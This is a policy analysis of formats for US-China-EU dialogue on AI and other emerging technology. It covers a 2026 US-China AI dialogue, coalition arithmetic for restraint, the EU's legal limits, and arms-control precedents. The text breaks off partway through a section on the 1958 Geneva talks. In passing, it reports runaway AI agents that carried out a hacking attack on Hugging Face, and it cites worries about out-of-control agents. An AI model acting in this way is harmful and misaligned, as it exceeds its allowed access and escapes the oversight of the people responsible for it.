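# Formats for a US-China-EU Dialogue on Emerging Technology: Summits, Exploratory Talks and Restraint Commitments

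## What the three formats are and which talks exist now

International talks on emerging technology deal with inventions that spread quickly and can do serious harm across borders, such as advanced AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The United States and China are obvious parties because they build the most capable AI systems, and the European Union has a claim because its rules bind companies that want to sell there. It is less clear which kind of meeting they should hold. There are three formats, which need different people with different powers and fail in different ways: presidents can meet for an afternoon, officials can spend two days comparing their concerns, or negotiators can work for years on a text that limits what each country may build.

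### Formats, tracks and terms

A summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, who can commit their countries on the spot. In exploratory talks, officials meet to learn each other's positions and set an agenda, without having to reach an agreement. Restraint talks aim at a restraint commitment, a promise not to build, test, deploy or use something, or to do so only within limits.

| | Summit | Exploratory talks | Restraint talks |
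| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who attends | Leaders and a few ministers | Officials below the leaders, often with technical staff | Delegations with instructions from their capitals, including lawyers and technical experts |
| Authority | Can commit the country at the table, though a treaty may still need ratification | Can state positions and agree on an agenda | Can settle wording within their instructions; the capital approves the result |
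| What success produces | A joint statement, or an order to officials to start work | A shared list of dangers, common terms, a date for the next meeting | A commitment with stated limits, and often a way to check it |
| What failure costs | Prestige, in public, and sometimes the talks below leader level too | Time | Trust: each side has shown what it would give up, and may now suspect the other of racing ahead |

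The formats differ most in the last row. A summit's collapse makes the news within an hour, but a failed round of exploratory talks can look much like a good one from outside, since officials return home with notes either way. That makes exploratory talks low-risk to start, but also easy to continue long after they have stopped being useful.

Governments can arrive at restraint with or without negotiating. In reciprocal unilateral restraint, one government announces a limit on its own and waits to see whether the other responds with a similar limit, with no signed agreement and possibly no meeting. In negotiated restraint, which the table describes, each side accepts a limit in exchange for the other's in an agreed text.

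Exploratory talks often include problem mapping, in which the parties agree on what the dangers are, how they arise and how to measure them. Private experts can do much of this work too. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks between private experts only Track 2, and talks that mix the two Track 1.5. Private experts at a Track 2 meeting can suggest ideas that no ministry is ready to endorse, but they cannot make promises on a government's behalf, so summits and negotiations over restraint are Track 1.

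A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. It does not change either side's capabilities. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a commitment, for example by sending inspectors to a factory or taking satellite photographs of a missile field. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Because that level changes, a promise about "frontier models" covers a different set of systems each year unless the parties tie it to a fixed measure.

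### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

The current talks are between the US and Chinese governments. Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced in a statement on gov.cn that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, described this as the end of a two-year freeze in formal talks on AI risks, which followed a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

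Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet made a formal announcement and that the American confirmation came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, aisafetychina reported, but they began after about eighteen.

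The first session took place in New York on September 20, as part of a round of trade talks. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) lists Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and said that follow-up would run through the same mechanism. "First" applies only to this channel, since the Geneva talks took place earlier through other ministries.

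The choice of channel matters because the same officials discuss AI risk and tariffs, and export controls on AI chips are closely related to both. This makes it easy for one side to propose linkage, in which progress on one issue depends on concessions on another, though no such bargain is on record.

After the New York session, Bessent told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI incidents. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he hoped for a common understanding of the main risks and named out-of-control AI agents and non-state actors among them. Senior officials were to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

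Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House then published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25, and the Chinese State Council published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the AI passages of both, which match almost sentence for sentence. Both governments promise a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", a next exchange around November, and a channel for incidents.

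The wording differs in three places, none of them large:

- **The name.** Washington has a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- **The date.** The next exchange was to occur "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese.
- **The status.** The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. The State Council wrote that they agreed on its establishment.

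"Super intelligence", the US name for the subject of the talks, covers the same ground as "AI". Trump disliked the term "AI" and proposed the new one as a replacement. The name is the detail most likely to mislead, because "super intelligence" has an older technical sense, a machine far more capable than any human, and a reader could conclude that Washington wants to discuss only some future system. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use its term. Official Chinese accounts still use "AI", including Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the same Saturday.

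The quoted passages from both governments don't name lead officials or list topics, and neither government promised to limit anything. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), called the Chinese statement "light on details" and saw no major breakthrough in the visit. But it also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who read the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability more durable.

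By the table above, this dialogue counts as exploratory talks with one confidence-building measure, the incident channel. Its participants are unusually senior for the format, but their task is to exchange views.

### Bessent's account and the November round

Bessent gave the fullest American statement of purpose on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. ChinaTechNews.com noted in *US Treasury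 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

In May Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state actors, in September he added runaway agents, and by November he was stressing misunderstanding between the two governments. The shift may only reflect different audiences, but the aims require different measures. Keeping models from criminals requires security at the laboratories and perhaps a policy on openly released models, while avoiding misunderstanding requires common terms and someone to call. Chinese Ambassador Xie Feng had said before the May visit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could cover nearly any safety topic.

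No public record has surfaced of the November round of the dialogue. On November 17 it was still only expected, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged closer communication on AI safety risks and mentions no session of the dialogue. Bessent, back from Shenzhen on November 20, said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He presented this as an achievement of the leaders' meeting, and the Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions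 no separate round.

English- and Chinese-language news coverage from those days therefore lists no participants in a November round and reports no result. The round may still have taken place, since officials could have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or met somewhere else in the last days of the month. Washington may even count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

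The two governments' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry made that public within a week, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI is weak evidence against a formal AI session before or during the summit. Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting this year.

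### Why AI, and why only two governments

Proposals for technology talks often cover several technologies, and Chinese analysts also group them together. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established Beijing think tank, which aisafetychina summarized in May, lists AI, quantum computing, blockchain and biotechnology as sources of new risk. It then argues for cooperation on AI, on the grounds that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, informational, financial and social problems at once, and that only China and the United States can get other countries to join.

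AI also overlaps with the other subjects. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported that, before the Beijing summit, analysts saw autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons as worries that Trump and Xi shared. An AI dialogue that covered such bioweapons would already include biotechnology.

Bessent explained the May agreement partly by the speed of AI progress, citing a sudden jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model and predicting similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. By September he could also point to an accident, a hacking attack by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. He blamed OpenAI's management for it, Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. The two governments also had a precedent to build on. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had affirmed that humans must keep control over the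 decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the Shenzhen meeting, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

A wider agenda would probably be harder to manage. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" even for AI, and recommends narrow topics such as methods of safety evaluation and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University does not want "AI security" to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Talks on "emerging technology" as a whole would also pull in semiconductors, over which the two governments are in open dispute. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met. That dispute would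 affect talks limited to AI too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the unsettled questions, along with who takes part and whether to bring in other countries.

No official three-way forum on record joins the United States, China and the European Union. The three-way summit in Shenzhen included Vladimir Putin rather than an EU leader. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) describes it as the first ever between the United States, China and Russia, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that its agreements concerned energy and nuclear risks. A forum that includes the EU would have to be designed without a track record, so most of the evidence about how it might work must come from arms control and from the two-way talks described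 here.

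## Which governments take part, and the place of the EU

The United States and China have chosen to hold their current AI talks without other governments. A third party would bring resources that they lack, but also its own disputes, approval procedures and suspicions. Whether the EU is worth including depends partly on how many parties must show restraint before restraint benefits them, and partly on what the EU can legally promise.

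### How many parties restraint needs

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling mathematically analyzed situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. He started with ice hockey, where players went without helmets even after one of them suffered a terrible head injury, many because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Governments considering limits on a technology are in a similar position.

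Suppose a government that exercises restraint loses 5 units, in sales or military advantage, and makes every member of the forum, itself included, 2 units better off. If *k* governments exercise restraint, each of them ends up with 2*k* − 5, while a member that carries on as before gets 2*k*.

| Members that restrain, out of three | Result for each that restrains | Result for each that does not |
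| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | +1 | – |

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the minimum viable coalition size, a term from game theory, as the smallest number of cooperators at which each does better than if everyone defected. Suppose three governments that restrain together each gain 1 compared with no government restraining, while two would each lose 1. The minimum viable coalition size is then three.

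A government that quits the group of three gets 4 instead of 1, as long as the other two carry on. But those two then lose 1 each, so they have reason to quit as well, which leaves everyone with zero. A government that expects this reaction will stay in and keep its 1.

A fourth member lets the group survive a defection but also makes it easier to exploit. If all four governments practice restraint, each gains 3. If one leaves, the other three still gain 1 each and have no reason to stop, so the one that left gains 6. The members therefore can't credibly threaten to dissolve the coalition if one defects.

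All of this assumes equal parties, but the real ones are very unequal. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. Suppose the benefits of restraint followed those shares and still added up to 6. American restraint would then be worth 4.5 to each member, Chinese restraint 0.9, and European restraint at most 0.6, even if the EU had all the remaining computing power. The United States and China could restrain themselves without the EU and gain 0.4 each. But if each gave up 5.5 by doing so instead of 5, they would lose 0.1 each, and European restraint could turn that loss into a gain.

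This shows that a small party matters only when the big ones are close to indifferent, but it doesn't settle anything about the EU, because nobody knows the real cost. Computing power is also a poor measure of some dangers. García Herrero (2026) reports in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that the American share of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, fell from around 70% to nearer 30% within a year, as cheap Chinese models took over. If the worry is criminals using whatever model is available, China's weight is far above 15%.

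Schelling's arithmetic also assumes that everyone can see who is restraining. A government that cheats in secret gains 4, while the other two lose 1 each and believe they are gaining. The arithmetic also leaves out the fear of losing a race. If one side thinks a short lead in AI could be decisive, carrying on alone is worth much more than 4 to it, and being left behind is a loss of much more than 1. Finally, the model leaves out the effort of negotiating, which grows with the number of parties. Two parties have one relationship to manage, three have three, and four have six.

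### What happened in Vienna and in the Iran talks

Disputes over who takes part have delayed talks for months before. Delegations from NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met in Vienna on January 31, 1973, to prepare talks on cutting troops in Central Europe. They did not hold a formal plenary session until May 14 because they could not agree whether the area of reductions should include Hungary, where the Soviet Union kept troops. Western governments wanted it included, partly to prevent the Soviet Union from moving divisions withdrawn from East Germany or Poland into Hungary. The Eastern side replied that if Hungary was included, Italy should be too.

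Hungary eventually took part with a special status, as Italy did, and the Western side put on record that the question was still open. The talks proper began on October 30, 1973, with eleven direct participants and eight special ones, and ended in February 1989 without an agreement. The dispute over Hungary did not cause that failure. The two sides never even agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had in the area. But the dispute took up three and a half months before they had discussed any troops. It was substantive because a country's status decided whether the troops on its soil would count.

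A European seat in AI talks could start a similar argument. If Washington brought an ally, Beijing might ask to bring a partner, and Russia would be an obvious candidate after the three-way summit in Shenzhen. The EU's status would also determine whether the agenda included European chipmaking machines and models or only American and Chinese ones.

The talks on Iran's nuclear programme are a more encouraging precedent. Britain, France and Germany opened them in 2003, when the United States would not talk to Iran, and the EU's foreign policy chief joined soon afterwards. The United States, Russia and China joined in 2006. From then on, the foreign policy chief coordinated for all six powers, through several changes of government and two changes in the EU post, until they reached an agreement with Iran in July 2015.

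Besides its secretarial role, the EU had its own oil embargo and financial sanctions to lift and a seat on the Joint Commission that oversaw the deal. The commission's eight members were Iran, the six powers and the EU. If Iran and the international inspectors could not settle a dispute over access to a site, five of the eight votes could decide what Iran had to do. The United States, the three European states and the EU together had exactly five. Russia and China accepted this rule for inspections in Iran, but Beijing seems very unlikely to accept it in a body that could order inspections in China.

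The Iran case differs from AI talks because six powers and the EU were negotiating about what a weaker state would give up, and none of them had to limit its own programme. The deal also depended on the strongest party. After Trump took the United States out in 2018, the Europeans stayed in and set up a company to handle payments for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Iran started to exceed the agreed limits in 2019. In Schelling's terms, the remaining coalition was too small for Iran to gain from restraint.

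### What the EU has to offer

The EU's main asset is a market of about 450 million people. A company that sells an AI model there has to follow the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, wherever it built the model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate them, reduce any large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

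As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is crude, but it gives the EU practice with the kind of fixed measure that a commitment on "frontier models" needs. García Herrero argues more broadly that Europe has the most complete set of rules for slowing AI down, with evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds in place, but that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use them.

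Market access gives the EU less leverage than it appears to, though. A developer that never offers a model in Europe mostly escapes the Act, and the EU cannot easily threaten to close its market when the US has recently shown that it can withhold models. In June 2026 US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded at the G7 summit by appealing to a "mutual interest" in European citizens and companies being able to use the best models safely.

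The Netherlands' position in chipmaking is harder to bypass because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Any plan to limit AI by limiting chips would eventually involve those machines. Calcara (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, describes how the US government pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting high-end machines to China, over ASML's opposition. The US government later pressed for controls on components too, which would affect the German firms Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

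But the Dutch government holds this leverage, because national governments issue export licences under EU rules. It has already used up some of that leverage at American request, without getting a Chinese concession in return. In three-way talks, China would probably ask for looser controls on lithography before it discussed anything else, a clear example of linkage.

The EU could also provide someone to chair the talks. In the Iran talks, an EU official kept negotiations going among governments that distrusted one another. To accept the EU in that role, the US and China would both need to see it as reasonably independent, and its 2026 record of independence is mixed.

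### What limits the EU

Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The one AI commitment that Bessent reported from Shenzhen was about the role of humans in military decisions, so the Commission could not have signed it on behalf of the member states' armed forces.

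REAIM, a series of international conferences on responsible military use of AI, produced the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) in the Spanish city of that name. In practice, Europe acted through individual states, with 22 of the 27 EU member states endorsing the declaration under their own names. The EU itself did not endorse it, nor did Poland, Slovakia, the three Baltic states, the United States or China.

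On civilian AI the EU can act as one, but slowly. Its procedure for binding agreements is in Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The Council, where the member governments sit, authorises the opening of negotiations.
2. The Commission negotiates.
3. The European Parliament gives its consent if the agreement covers a field in which it would be a full co-legislator at home. Otherwise the Council only has to consult it.
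4. The Council concludes the agreement.

The European Parliament was a co-legislator on the AI Act, so a binding deal on the same subject would almost certainly need its consent. A deal that also touched on security would probably need ratification by every member state.

None of this applies to talks that only exchange views, and a non-binding text avoids Article 218. But agreeing to a non-binding text can still take the EU months, as it did with Pax Silica, the alliance on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals that the US launched in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, the Commission asked the member states' representatives for permission to negotiate joining on a non-binding basis. Paulic, in *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*, reports that there was broad support but that France would have voted against, and the representatives did not give permission.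 They gave it in early June. The Commission signed on June 25 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), 90 days after the failed attempt.

The delay came from a substantive disagreement. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, although the French government disputed that it alone had held up the mandate. The Commission wanted governments to join as a bloc, but Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually. The US government can therefore approach member states one by one, which is another limit on the EU as a negotiating party. Calcara found it unclear whether the US government had deliberately left the EU out of the initiative's first months to deal with member states directly.

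Member states differ on China too. Calcara sees no clear, unified EU position, while the US government openly treats China as a threat. Without an agreed position on China, an EU representative would have little freedom to negotiate in three-way talks with China and the US.

### Five ways to seat the EU

These powers and limits suggest five designs, from a full seat to a place in the queue.

| Design | What the EU could do | What it requires | Main weakness |
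| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full party | Speak, block and sign in its own name | A Council mandate for any agreement, often Parliament's consent | Slow, and unable to commit anyone's armed forces |
| EU with selected member states | Cover regulation, while the states cover security and export licences | A decision on which states go | China may see several seats for one side; the states left out may object |
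| Observer | Listen, and submit technical papers | An invitation from both Washington and Beijing | No say over the text |
| Parallel bilateral talks | Hold its own talks with each of the two | Two dialogues that keep each other informed | The two sets of terms may drift apart |
| Later accession | Join a text that already exists | A clause that lets others in | Others have written the terms |

A full seat for the EU is the neatest option in theory, and it suits talks on civilian subjects that the EU already regulates, such as how to evaluate a model or what counts as a serious incident. It fits a restraint commitment badly, because any limit worth having would cover military systems, and the EU would be making promises about systems it does not control.

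Adding selected member states solves that problem. This was the Iran arrangement, and European leaders have just chosen it again for the Ukraine peace talks. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that two EU institutions and five countries (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland) will form one negotiating team. European Council President António Costa said that Europe must speak with "one clear and united voice", but the team has seven participants, including Britain, which is outside the EU. The list for AI would be different. The Netherlands would have to be on it because of ASML, Germany has the optics and laser suppliers, and France has both a leading AI company, Mistral, and nuclear weapons. Italy and Poland would then question why they were left out after being included for Ukraine.

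An observer seat requires little of the two main parties, and the EU could take it without a negotiating mandate. Its value depends on whether observers can stay for sensitive discussions. The hosts seem likely to ask them to leave, in which case the EU would hear mostly information that a communiqué would include anyway.

Parallel talks need only the partner's agreement, and there is some experience with them. The EU and the United States ran a Trade and Technology Council from 2021, with AI on its agenda. At its 2023 meeting in Luleå, Sweden, the American side wanted strong language about China's "anticompetitive" practices. Bermingham, in *US and EU officials developing guidelines for AI and other new tech*, reports that EU negotiators watered this down until the joint statement mentioned China only twice. Officials at the same meeting promised a draft code of conduct for AI within weeks.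 The two partners could therefore work together on AI while disagreeing about China, which would have been harder with a Chinese delegation in the room. The risk is that the EU would end up defining a dangerous model one way in its talks with Washington and another way in its talks with Beijing.

Joining later has the worst record for governments that care about the terms. France and China stayed out of the 1963 test ban that others had negotiated, and both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The EU is less likely to stay out because of pride, but an AI agreement that the US and China wrote alone might conflict with the AI Act, for example by keeping secret the incident reports that European law requires companies to file. The EU would then have to change its law or stay out.

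The EU could use these designs in sequence, starting with parallel talks and an observer seat in technical sessions, then bringing in selected member states if the subject turned to limits. It would then seek a mandate only once there was something to negotiate. This depends on the United States and China telling the EU in time that the subject is about to change.

### Wider and rival groupings

Another objection to a three-way forum is that many forums already exist. Of the new ones, only the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance clearly includes all three parties. It was open to all 193 UN member states and first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe how differently the major powers used it. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The EU sent the director-general of the Commission's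 technology department, who asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank first capacity-building, or help for countries that lack computers, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A forum in which most governments want access to AI is an unpromising place to seek limits on it. The forum may also be short-lived, since its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

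The UN's scientific panel on AI could be more useful to the three parties than the dialogue. It has 40 members from all regions, has a three-year term and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. If American, Chinese and European officials wanted a list of dangers that none of them had written, they could start with the panel's. Its first report also documents how far methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do.

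The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, has fewer members and more specific promises. According to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call reaches some of the companies that build frontier models directly, while most treaties can reach them only through governments. But a company that holds back under the Call has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, which puts it in the same position as Schelling's two governments that lose 1 each.

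Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization have a different purpose, as coalitions in the competition itself. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Its architect, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, was blunter in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, where he said his second aim in the AI race was to make American-led systems the global default. By the end of June 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories, including the EU. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists critics' objections that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

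China's organisation began as a proposal by Premier Li Qiang in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. García Herrero describes it as centred on open-source models and the Global South, and thinks Beijing's language of responsible governance is also a business opportunity. Each of the two groupings could set common safety rules for its own members, but neither can produce restraint between the United States and China, because each exists largely to make one country less dependent on the other or to win customers from it.

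Membership in Pax Silica will make it harder for the EU to act as a neutral chair in any three-way forum, because it involves coordinating chip supply with Washington. Chinese commentators were quick to point out drawbacks of joining. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Ding Chun of Fudan University warns that the initiative could subject Europe to American rules that reach beyond US borders and erode its strategic independence.

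But the EU has kept some distance. In November the US government proposed to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten countries signed the resulting declaration in San Francisco on November 15. The list in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) includes Britain, Japan and India, but neither the EU nor any of its member states. They may still sign. For now the EU belongs to the US-led group only at its loosest level, which might help it a little in dealing with Beijing.

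### Two first, or three from the start

None of the three governments is pressing for a three-way forum. Washington prefers to discuss shared dangers with China and supply chains with its allies, in separate talks. During Xi's September visit, Trump wrote that he wanted AI "exactly where it is", so his aims are modest even for the two-way talks. Beijing deals with Washington directly on AI risk and offers everyone else its new organisation. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said publicly whether it would accept EU participation.

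The EU has been clearer about its complaints than about what it wants. Von der Leyen endorsed a slower pace for AI in her State of the Union speech on September 16. Members of the European Parliament gave the speech a mixed response, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). At the UN General Assembly, García Herrero reports, eight of the 27 EU countries supported an appeal to bring frontier models under control, too few for a common position. When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on November 13, they talked mainly about investment. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes no request to join the US-China dialogue.

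The best case for starting with only the United States and China is that restraint requires both of them and could work without anyone else. Together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. They already have a dialogue led by ministers, and they can agree on an incident channel without waiting for a vote in Brussels. Adding the EU would, at least in China's eyes, set two allies against one opponent. China would have an incentive to split the allies, and the United States would have to negotiate with Europe before each session. If the talks fail at the exploratory stage, the EU will have lost little by being absent.

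Supporters of a European seat from the beginning can answer that early talks fix the terms. Once Washington and Beijing have agreed on what a frontier model is, or on what counts as an incident, they will not reopen the question for a government that joins later. European leaders also worry that any part of US export policy could change in a deal with China, as Calcara reports, and so far they have had to find out afterwards. If the talks ever produce limits on chips, the Dutch government will have to carry out some of them, and it would do so more willingly if it had helped negotiate them. Supporters can also cite the experience with Iran, when the Europeans kept a channel open for three years while Washington was not ready to use it. The US-China dialogue on AI has already stopped once, for two years after Geneva, and had no other participant to keep it going.

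García Herrero expects the US and China to manage their incidents bilaterally while the EU regulates products it does not make. "Rules without leverage are not governance", she writes. That seems too harsh for chipmaking equipment but about right for frontier models, where Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) also finds that the EU lacks the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models to compete on equal terms.

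For now, the case for limiting the dialogue to the US and China is stronger. Its task is to exchange views, and a European delegation would slow it down while adding little that a written paper could not. If the talks turn to limits on chips or computing power, at least the Netherlands would have to take part, and the natural format would include the EU and selected member states.

Washington and Beijing still have to settle which incidents belong in their new channel, and this agenda item should not wait that long. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission. If the US-China definition differs from the EU's, a company such as OpenAI could have to classify the same accident differently for two sets of officials. American and Chinese officials could avoid that by asking Brussels for its reporting rules before settling theirs.

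## Who sits in the delegations: diplomats, technical experts and companies

Once governments agree to talk, each chooses its delegates and tells them what they may discuss. These instructions can matter more than who is sent. Two meetings in Geneva, more than six decades apart, failed because in each case the two sides had come to talk about different things.

### Geneva, 1958: inspection or disarmament

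On July 2, 1958, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed to President Dwight Eisenhower that experts study how to prevent a surprise attack. He wanted any controls to be combined with steps toward disarmament. In Washington, the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) prepared for "discussions (not negotiations)" between experts. Its members, who included Air Force general Curtis LeMay, concluded that inspection alone could not greatly reduce the danger, and that the talks would probably achieve little unless they also covered limits on forces.

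The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted the delegation to discuss only inspection, while the State Department sided with the working group. Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, described the dispute to Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian. Privately, the military argued that technical talks don't stay technical. American and Soviet experts had agreed that summer on how to detect nuclear tests, and officers complained that the agreement had pushed the United States into suspending tests before any inspection system existed. They expected the same to happen with bombers and missiles.

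The Joint Chiefs largely got their way. The CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (September 9, 1958) had already warned that the Soviet side might give the talks "a political turn from the outset". It also explained that the test-detection talks were a poor guide to talks on surprise attack, because they had dealt with a narrow subject and required nobody to disclose military secrets, whereas surprise attack involved almost every weapon both sides had.

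The conference opened on November 10, with the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania on the other. William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the American delegation, which included the chemist George Kistiakowsky and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, led the other side, though eleven of the nineteen Warsaw Pact delegates named in TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958) held military rank. The delegates had the expertise to discuss inspection, but their governments had sent them to discuss other subjects.

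The Soviet government wrote in its note that studying surprise attack without taking steps toward disarmament was useless. According to Moscow radio, Kuznetsov's opening speech called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closing of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. Foster did not mention disarmament. He spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while the Soviet side insisted on "preventing" it.

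The two sides never agreed on an agenda. The Western experts submitted papers on inspection methods, while the Soviet delegation proposed control posts at railway junctions, ports and highways, along with aerial photography of a zone extending 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. The Soviets treated long-range missiles as outside the discussion. Little joint work took place. In a memo in the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959), the American missile specialists wrote that they would probably have needed a calculator, graph paper and logarithm tables if they had held actual working sessions with the Soviets.

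The five Western countries' missile specialists did not meet as a group until November 25, two weeks after the talks opened. The Americans could not show even their French and Italian allies what they knew about American or Soviet missiles, so they cited the trade magazine *Aviation Week* instead.

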